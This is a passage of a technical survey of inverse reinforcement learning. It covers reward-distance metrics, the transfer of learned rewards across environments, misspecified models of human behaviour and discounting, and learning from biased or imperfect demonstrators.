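EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so Gleave and colleagues present it as a way to judge a reward before anyone knows where the reward will be used. But as the table shows, EPIC can miss a fault completely if the coverage leaves out the transitions where the fault matters.

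Gleave and colleagues show the same weakness with a reward they call Mirage. It matches the true reward in their maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward is only 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and almost zero on the expert's transitions. The distance rises to 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which reaches the spot more often. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

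The justification for EPIC is a bound on regret, the true reward that an agent loses by optimising the wrong one. For a true reward $r_1$, another reward $r_2$ and their optimal policies $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$,

$$J_1(\pi_1^*) - J_1(\pi_2^*) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\|r_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_1, r_2)$$

Here $J_1$ is the expected total of $r_1$. At every step, each policy's probability of making a given transition must be at most $K$ times the coverage's probability for that transition. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage omits, no finite $K$ exists and the bound doesn't apply.

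The bound is also loose. With uniform coverage in the two-state world, $K$ is 8 and the factor multiplying the distance is at least 900. An agent that starts in A can lose at most 9, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.01.

EPIC still worked well in the maze. With the mixed coverage, the rewards learned from labels and preferences had distances of 0.026 and 0.057 from the true reward, while the two adversarial rewards had distances of 0.404 and 0.894. This is further evidence that the adversarial rewards were wrong, not just hard to optimise.

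### A distance for one environment

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the opposite approach and fix the environment. Their distances first put each reward in a canonical form, for instance

$$c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

where $\pi$ is any fixed policy, such as a random one, and $V^\pi$ is its value under $r$. The subtraction removes shaping, and the average over next states removes reward that merely moves between an action's possible outcomes. The next step divides each canonical form by its size, and the last measures the distance between the results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1.

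With the original transitions, the shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true one. After the swap, the true reward's canonical form is still 0.45 for actions that lead to B and −0.45 for those that lead to A, but the shaped reward's is −4.05 and 4.05, respectively. Dividing each form by its size makes them exact opposites, so the distance is 1 and the shaped reward ranks all policies in reverse.

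Skalse and colleagues prove a regret bound for every distance in this family. Suppose $r_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(r_1, r_2)$$

for a constant $U$ that depends on the environment. This covers any pair of policies, including the half-trained ones that a real agent passes through. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some switch approved by $r_2$ is costly. EPIC has neither property in this form.

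Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. If actions have no effect, all policies earn the same reward, so regret is always zero. Defining the distance for one specific environment avoids this problem, but one then has to recompute it for every new environment.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random worlds with 32 states. The correlation with actual regret was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC when both used the same norms. In a simulated robot-arm task, however, sampling noise inflated the estimates. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0 but was estimated at 0.90, while the negative of the true reward was estimated at 1.71. The estimates still put the two in the right order, so they can rank rewards in such a task, but a single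 value is not very informative.

### When nearly right is good enough

Two environments can together determine the reward if the learner knows the expert's policy in each exactly, but a learner never has exact knowledge of the policy from a finite number of recordings. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) therefore calls a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable if, in every environment of interest, an agent that optimises it is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal under the expert's own reward.

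In one example, the exact theory is misleading. An expert prefers state 1 to state 0. In the first environment, it lands in state 0 with probability 75% whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in one state raises it by a small amount $\beta$. The two environments meet the condition for exact identification for any $\beta$ above zero. But when $\beta$ is tiny, the expert acts almost at random in both, and the opposite of its reward explains the recordings nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment where actions matter more, an agent with the reversed reward loses about 4.8.

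What matters is how much the environments differ, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with an angle. The shapings that leave behaviour unchanged in one environment form a flat subspace of the space of rewards. Two such subspaces always share the constant rewards. Let $\theta$ be the smallest angle between them once the constants are set aside. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then it is $\varepsilon$-transferable to every environment with the same states, actions and discount, where

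$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the problem. At small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times worse.

The angle between the original two-state world and the swapped one is 84°, close to the maximum of 90°. If each action in the second environment instead had the other action's normal effect only 10% of the time, the angle would be about 6°, and the factor $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$ would be roughly 150 times larger.

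A reward learned in a single training environment still transfers to environments that are similar enough. The bound then includes a term that more recordings don't reduce. This term is proportional to $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the training environment and the new one.

These bounds indicate what helps, but they are not suited to calculating how much data one needs. With ordinary entropy, $1/\sigma$ grows exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$. For two actions, a discount of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, the multiplier on $\hat\varepsilon$ exceeds a trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and that they describe a worst case.

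An experiment in a windy gridworld supports the idea that a reward transfers better when it is learned from more different environments. The reward was learned from two experts, one acting in a north wind and the other in an east wind. It was then tested in a south wind, and separately with no wind but rearranged actions. The reward transferred better when the training winds were stronger, which made the two training environments more different.

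### Choosing where to watch the expert

A learner that can choose its training environments should choose informative ones. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) estimates how sensitive the best behaviour in each available environment is to each direction in which the reward might be wrong. It then requests a demonstration in the environment that is most sensitive in the directions the learner knows least about.

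Their guarantee for an environment outside the training set has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the training environments, so more data from those environments does not reduce it.

The test used random worlds with 20 states, five actions and ten training environments. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. In the "even" column, all the training environments differed strongly from one another, and in the "uneven" column, some were much more alike than others.

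| What the learner transfers | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively throughout | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward from Ho and Ermon's discriminator, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One robust policy, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

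With only one training environment, the recovered reward transferred worse than a cloned policy in both columns. This counts against the old claim that the reward is the most transferable description of a task, though it is unsurprising when the reward can depend freely on the state and action. In the even column, learning from several environments mattered far more than whether a reward or a policy was learned. In the uneven column, taking each environment in turn improved the reward only modestly, and the robust policy did worse than the cloned one. Active selection helped quite a lot in the uneven column but only a little in the even one.

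The guarantee applies to the version that first has to try every environment in turn for a while, not to the one that chose actively from the start. The version with the guarantee scored 2.93 and 13.63.

In a set of 100 random mazes, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no path to a goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same to it. A person might well search for a way through or give up, so the value of these demonstrations depends heavily on the behaviour model.

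### What nobody has compared

All the transfer scores above come from artificial experts whose rewards the researchers knew. People's rewards are unknown, so researchers can only change the environment and see whether the forecast holds. According to Rawat and Rust, the Danish car study predicts that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon emissions. Only a real tax change could test this prediction, and a correct forecast would support only those estimated preferences that affect how people respond to the change.

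Researchers have compared maximum margin, Boltzmann choice and maximum entropy on the same held-out trips, in Pittsburgh and for Google Maps. The transfer experiments covered a much narrower range of methods. Fu and colleagues compared two adversarial methods, each with two classes of reward. Villin and colleagues varied where the demonstrations came from, but all their rewards except the discriminator's came from the same entropy-based objective. Neither experiment included a margin method or a Bayesian average. Lazzati and Metelli cite earlier experiments as evidence that planning with an arbitrary feasible reward often generalises badly, but their own simulations of the average reward had no true reward to compare it with.

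A fair comparison would give every selection rule the same demonstrations and the same class of rewards, then change the environment. The class should be the same because it can matter far more than the rule, as it did for Google Maps.

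## When the expert does not act as the method assumes

In most of the experiments described so far, an artificial expert supplied the demonstrations and acted roughly as the learner assumed. People fit such assumptions less well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that treats people as optimal apart from random slips can't represent the student's underestimate of the work, so it may infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines.

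Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science. Every model of a human expert's behaviour is therefore misspecified to some degree, and the important question is which errors are harmful.

### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition of a harmless error. Let $f$ be the learner's behaviour model, a function that turns a reward into a policy, and let $g$ be the way the expert really acts. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy $g(r^*)$ and returns some reward $\hat r$ with $f(\hat r) = g(r^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

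1. Whenever $f(r_1) = g(r_2)$, the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equivalent.
2. Whenever $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$, they are also equivalent, so the learner succeeds when its model is right.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce too.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which experts each model is robust to under each standard.

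| Learner's model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice | Any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann experts with another temperature |
| Soft-optimality | Soft-optimal experts with another temperature, and some others that are hard to describe | Soft-optimal experts with another temperature |

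A learner that assumes the expert is exactly optimal infers too much from every action. If two routes are equally good and the expert always takes the same one out of habit, the learner infers that the other is worse.

Assuming Boltzmann choice is more robust. Suppose an expert in the two-state world picks the better action 75% of the time, however much better it is. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with $\alpha = 1$ infers that B is worth 1.22 more than A. The size of that gap is meaningless, since the expert would act the same way for any gap, but the learner is right that B is better. In larger worlds, the learner can still misjudge how bad the other policies are, because the expert makes disastrous mistakes as often as trivial ones and the learner therefore infers that all mistakes are about equally bad.

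A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice can draw the wrong conclusion from a soft-optimal expert. Suppose one door leads to a prize worth 1, and another leads to a choice of ten prizes worth 0.9 each. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the soft value of the ten prizes is $0.9 + \log 10 \approx 3.2$. A soft-optimal expert therefore takes the second door 90% of the time, and the learner wrongly concludes that it is the better door.

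### Small errors that reverse the reward

The 2023 results do not distinguish a tiny error in the reward from a huge one. In 2024, Skalse and Abate replaced equivalence with a STARC distance, which reaches 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Under the new definition, a model is $\varepsilon$-robust if the distance in the first two conditions is at most $\varepsilon$. By this measure, a nearly correct model can give a very wrong reward, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct reward.

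One result shows that a small error in the observed policy can lead to confusion between very different rewards. It applies to any behaviour model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, such as Boltzmann choice or soft-optimality, provided the class of rewards includes every reward of some fixed size. For example, the rewards (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) in the two-state world are equally large but rank all policies in opposite orders. With $\alpha = 1$, a soft-optimal expert takes the action towards B 50.2% of the time under one and 49.8% under the other, so misjudging the policy by less than half a percentage point is enough to confuse them.

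How much this matters depends on why the expert seems indifferent. If the states really differ by only 0.01, mixing them up does little harm. But an expert who cares a great deal and acts very erratically would look the same, and in that case the mistake is serious.

The results for errors in the discount and the transitions cover all three standard behaviour models. If the reward can be any function of the state, the action and the next state, even a tiny error in the discount can put the learned reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which is the distance between two unrelated rewards. The only other condition is that actions affect where the agent goes. The same holds for any error in the transitions. For example, two rewards can be identical on average on a slippery grid, where each move ends in one of three neighbouring squares, but opposite on a dry one.

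Skalse and Abate explain the discount result with a world in which the agent can go straight to the goal or stop at one state on the way. Suppose the direct route gives zero reward, and the detour gives a reward of $-89.5$ at the first step and $100$ at the second. With a discount of 0.9, the detour is worth $-89.5 + 90 = 0.5$, and a soft-optimal expert with $\alpha = 1$ takes it 62% of the time.

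Suppose the learner knows about the 100 but not the cost, and assumes a discount of 0.91. To explain the 62%, it infers a cost of 90.5, since $-90.5 + 91 = 0.5$. This estimate is off by only about 1%. But at the true discount, the inferred reward makes the detour worth $-90.5 + 90 = -0.5$, so it ranks the two routes in the wrong order, and an agent that maximises it takes the direct route.

The reversal happens only when large rewards nearly cancel. If the detour gave a reward of −0.4 and then 1, it would still be worth 0.5, and the same mistake about the discount would change the inferred first reward only to −0.41. At the true discount, the detour would then seem to be worth 0.49, close to its actual value. In the two-state world with one reward per state, a learner that assumes a discount of 0.5 instead of 0.9 infers a gap of 1.8 instead of 1, which is only a rescaling.

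Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail, and that restricting the rewards might avoid the problem. However, the expert's actual reward has to satisfy the restriction. Education and saving involve large costs now and large benefits later, so the cancelling case isn't far-fetched.

### Choosing the wrong discount on purpose

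A person's discount is hard to know. Skalse and Abate cite a sizeable literature on estimating it, in which the estimates vary fairly widely. The designer of an IRL method usually picks a value by hand, which makes the discount as much a part of the behaviour model as the temperature.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a discount below the true one often gives better imitation. They compare the expert with an agent that plans using both the learned reward and the learner's discount $\hat\gamma$. The loss is the most that this agent falls short of the expert from any starting state, measured by the true reward and the true discount $\gamma_0$. With $N$ recorded actions and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, they bound the loss with probability $1-\delta$ by

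$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

where $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ is the set of policies that some candidate reward makes optimal at the discount $\hat\gamma$. The left-hand term is the error from having too little data, which grows as the learner looks further ahead. The right-hand term is the cost of planning with too short a horizon, which shrinks.

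The trade-off is easier to see in terms of the horizon $H = 1/(1-\hat\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. Write $H_0$ for the true horizon and $s$ for the square root. In units of $R_{\max}$, the bound becomes

$$H_0 - H + 2sH^2$$

If $s$ were the same for all discounts, the best horizon would be $1/(4s)$, which grows with the square root of the amount of data. With $s = 0.05$, the best horizon is 5 steps, or a discount of 0.8, even if the true discount is 0.99 and the true horizon is 100 steps.

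The bound explains why there might be a best horizon but is too loose to use for finding it. In this example it guarantees a loss of at most 97.5, but no policy can lose more than 100.

Xu and colleagues also argue that longer horizons allow more policies to be optimal, from a single one at a discount of zero to nearly all of them as the discount approaches 1. They assume that each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, but the argument seems to need a stronger condition. For any policy, a reward of 1 for its actions and 0 for all others meets their condition and makes the policy optimal at every discount, so the number of policies that can be optimal shouldn't change. The trade-off doesn't depend on this argument, because the factor $(1-\hat\gamma)^2$ is enough to produce it.

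They tested the idea with Ng and Russell's linear programme and with maximum entropy IRL. Two of the four tasks were gridworlds with a few scattered goals, one with 100 cells and one with 225. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. The true discount was 0.99. They scored each result by counting the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's.

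A discount below 0.99 did best in all four tasks, for both methods and for every amount of data. When data were limited, the number of errors generally fell and then climbed sharply as the discount rose. To choose a discount, the researchers drew 20 candidates at random between 0 and 0.99, learned a reward for each from 80% of the data, and kept the discount whose reward best predicted the other 20%. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy. The researchers didn't test discounts above 0.99.

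One result doesn't fit the bound. With very little data, the bound favours the shortest horizon, but the best discount factor for the linear programme was high. It fell as the data increased, then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that looking ahead helps the learner guess what the expert would do in states missing from the recordings, an effect the bound doesn't include.

These findings are compatible with the damage a wrong discount did in the detour example. The learner there assumed a discount of 0.91 and inferred a cost of 90.5. An agent that plans with both numbers values the detour at 0.5 and copies the expert perfectly, because the two errors cancel. They stop cancelling when someone uses the learned reward with the true discount. Xu and colleagues measure imitation and always keep the learned reward together with the discount used to learn it, whereas Skalse and Abate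 ask whether the reward is right.

At a discount of zero, the soft-optimal formula gives the log-policy reward, up to a constant in each state. A shorter horizon therefore moves IRL closer to copying actions. This helps when data are scarce and the environment stays the same, but it is a poor way to find out what the expert wants.

### Biases that reveal more than they hide

Short-sightedness is one of eight departures from rationality that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated. A rational planner computes the value of each state by repeating the update

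$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

Each simulated person uses a version with one part altered.

| Irrationality | What changes in the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Each probability goes to the power $n$ before rescaling, so a large $n$ makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
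| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or less |
| Prospect bias | Gains count as $\log(1+r)$ and losses as $-c\log(1+\lvert r\rvert)$ |
| Extremal | The person cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Myopic discount | $\gamma$ is too low |
| Short planning | The person looks only $h$ steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value drops steeply in the near future and slowly after that |

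The researchers generated 20 random worlds with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew exactly which irrationality the person had and how strong it was, and computed the exact posterior over rewards. With 30 recorded actions, every type of irrationality except prospect bias had at least one setting that was more informative about the reward than rational behaviour. Strong optimism was the most informative.

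A person's behavior is informative about their reward when different rewards would make them behave differently, but rational people often behave the same way under many rewards. In one gridworld, a rational person walks around a hole to reach a prize of 4, whether a smaller prize nearby is worth 1 or 0. Someone who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller prize if it is worth 1, so their route reveals its value.

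In a driving simulator with four possible rewards, the learner started with a 25% probability on each. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, it still gave the true reward a probability of about 25% on average, compared with about 50% after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead. The short-sighted driver's demonstrations were more useful for inferring the reward, but they could be terrible to imitate, because when speed mattered enough to that driver, they left the road to overtake the car in front.

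Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann choice when the person was irrational in some other way. The errors were so large that the learner could do better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its prior. In the gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a small prize because they can't see the large one further off, and the learner concludes that the small prize is worth nearly as much. The Boltzmann model has no guarantee for this kind of expert, because a short-sighted person often prefers the worse action.

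Learners that knew the type of irrationality but not its strength often did better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was often true of learners that confused a low discount factor with a short planning horizon. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. One likely reason is that the random worlds had only 64 possible reward functions, with rewards in just three of the states, which leaves little room for large rewards that cancel out.

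This study used only simulated people, and the researchers knew the biases because they had programmed them. The researchers point out that an experiment with real people would be hard to score, since nobody can observe a person's true reward. A learner that watches a real person has to infer both the reward and the biases.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their skill and biases. They describe the person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner sees only the policy $p(R)$.

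For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

In the two-state world, the expert who goes to B and stays there may be a perfect planner who prefers B, or a perfectly perverse planner who prefers A and always chooses what it likes least. If the two actions swap effects, both experts still go to B. Watching an expert in several environments can settle the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it can't tell these two experts apart, because they act alike in every environment.

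The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this situation with two scientific theories that always make the same predictions. Evidence can never change their relative probability, and either one works equally well for forecasting. But the choice matters to someone who wants to help the expert, because helping means bringing it to B under one hypothesis and keeping it in A under the other.

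Choosing a policy to limit the worst-case loss doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has a worst-case loss of at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose each state in the two-state world gives a reward between −1 and 1. A helper who acts for the expert can lose 18 by going to the wrong state, while one who picks actions at random loses at most 9, which is the smallest worst-case loss any policy can have.

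Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, although it might seem to rule out absurd planners such as the perverse ones. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows.

1. Anyone who has a pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few extra lines of code. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
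2. A few lines also turn the policy into a useless pair. One such pair is a planner that ignores rewards, together with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that looks only at the next reward, together with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes.
3. These useless pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. A sensible account of a human, which states both the goals and the biases, is probably longer.
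4. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner hardly changes the length. The perverse version of a sensible account is thus about as simple as the original.

The argument depends on the choice of programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this, but it would be odd to base a claim about human preferences on a language designed to give the right answer.

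The shortest program for a person's policy may well work by computing what would satisfy the person's goals. If so, the useless pair also contains those goals, but they are in the planner and the reward is empty. Simplicity helps the learner find a good predictor of behaviour, but not decide which part of the predictor to call the reward.

### Assumptions that can separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation can't supply. They add that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

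Standard IRL assumes that the expert is close to optimal. This rules out a planner that minimizes its own reward, but not a reward of 1 for each action the expert takes, since the expert is optimal under that reward. To exclude that reward, the learner also has to restrict the possible rewards, for instance to those that depend only on the state.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy, with layers that resemble the steps of planning. In one version, the true reward is known for some of the person's tasks, and the network learns from those tasks how the person plans. The learner then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward for each remaining task until the network's output matches what the person did. In the other version, no rewards are known, and the learner fits the network and the rewards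 together while pulling the network towards optimal planning.

Both versions assume that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have special habits for particular tasks. Known rewards also need a source, and people's reports of what they want may be biased too.

Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. An exact planner did better even with a slightly wrong model of the person. Chan and colleagues later found large gains from using the right model in small random worlds, where they could plan exactly. This suggests that the problem was the network rather than the idea of modelling biases.

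Economists usually fix the planner in advance. They assume that the agent optimises exactly, that its hidden payoffs follow a known distribution, and that one action in each state has a known reward. They can then estimate the discount factor from a change that affects only future payoffs (an exclusion restriction).

In the detour example, the expert takes the detour 62% of the time. Adding 1 to what the detour pays at the first step raises that share to 82%, while adding 1 at the second step instead raises it to 80%. The log-odds increase by 1 and 0.9 respectively, and the ratio of the second increase to the first is the discount factor. This method is elegant, but it needs thousands of choices to tell 80% from 82%. It also assumes that the expert likes being paid. Few people would object to that, but it is another normative assumption, because a perverse planner that hated money would respond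 in exactly the same way.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) express the normative assumption numerically in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They use recordings from several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. For each demonstrator, someone declares an upper limit on how far their total reward falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function that is consistent with all the limits, and it doesn't need a formula for how the demonstrators make mistakes.

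To fix the scale, suppose that the rewards in the two-state world are non-negative and add up to 1. If the true reward gives 1 for B and 0 for A, the slow expert loses 0.9 by waiting one step before going to B. If someone declares a limit of 0.9 on this loss, the learner keeps the true reward, but it also keeps some rewards that slightly favour A, up to 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B. If someone declares a limit of only 0.5, the learner discards the true reward. All the guarantees therefore assume that the declared limits are high enough.

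Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the optimal policy and the limits on their shortfalls are small. They also prove a version for when no demonstrator is close to optimal, which requires that for each seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's shortfall would exceed their limit if that reward were the true one. In practice, the demonstrators need to have different strengths, and their limits must not be much higher than their real shortfalls.

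The test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the others. The score measured how far the policy that uses every portal correctly falls short of the best possible under the learned reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the score for maximum entropy IRL barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum entropy IRL fits the pooled recordings, in which nearly every demonstrator walks past any given portal, so it treats walking past as good behaviour.

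The score is a weak test by itself, because a constant reward would get a perfect 0. To avoid such rewards, the method picks the one in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a policy assumed to be poor, the rule Kim, Zhang and colleagues used for a single expert.

A second experiment used a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The researchers measured how often the learned model ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one mistake. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

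The limits are hard to set because whoever sets them has to know roughly how good each demonstrator is. When nobody knows this, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation set, which works only if somebody can already recognise good performance.
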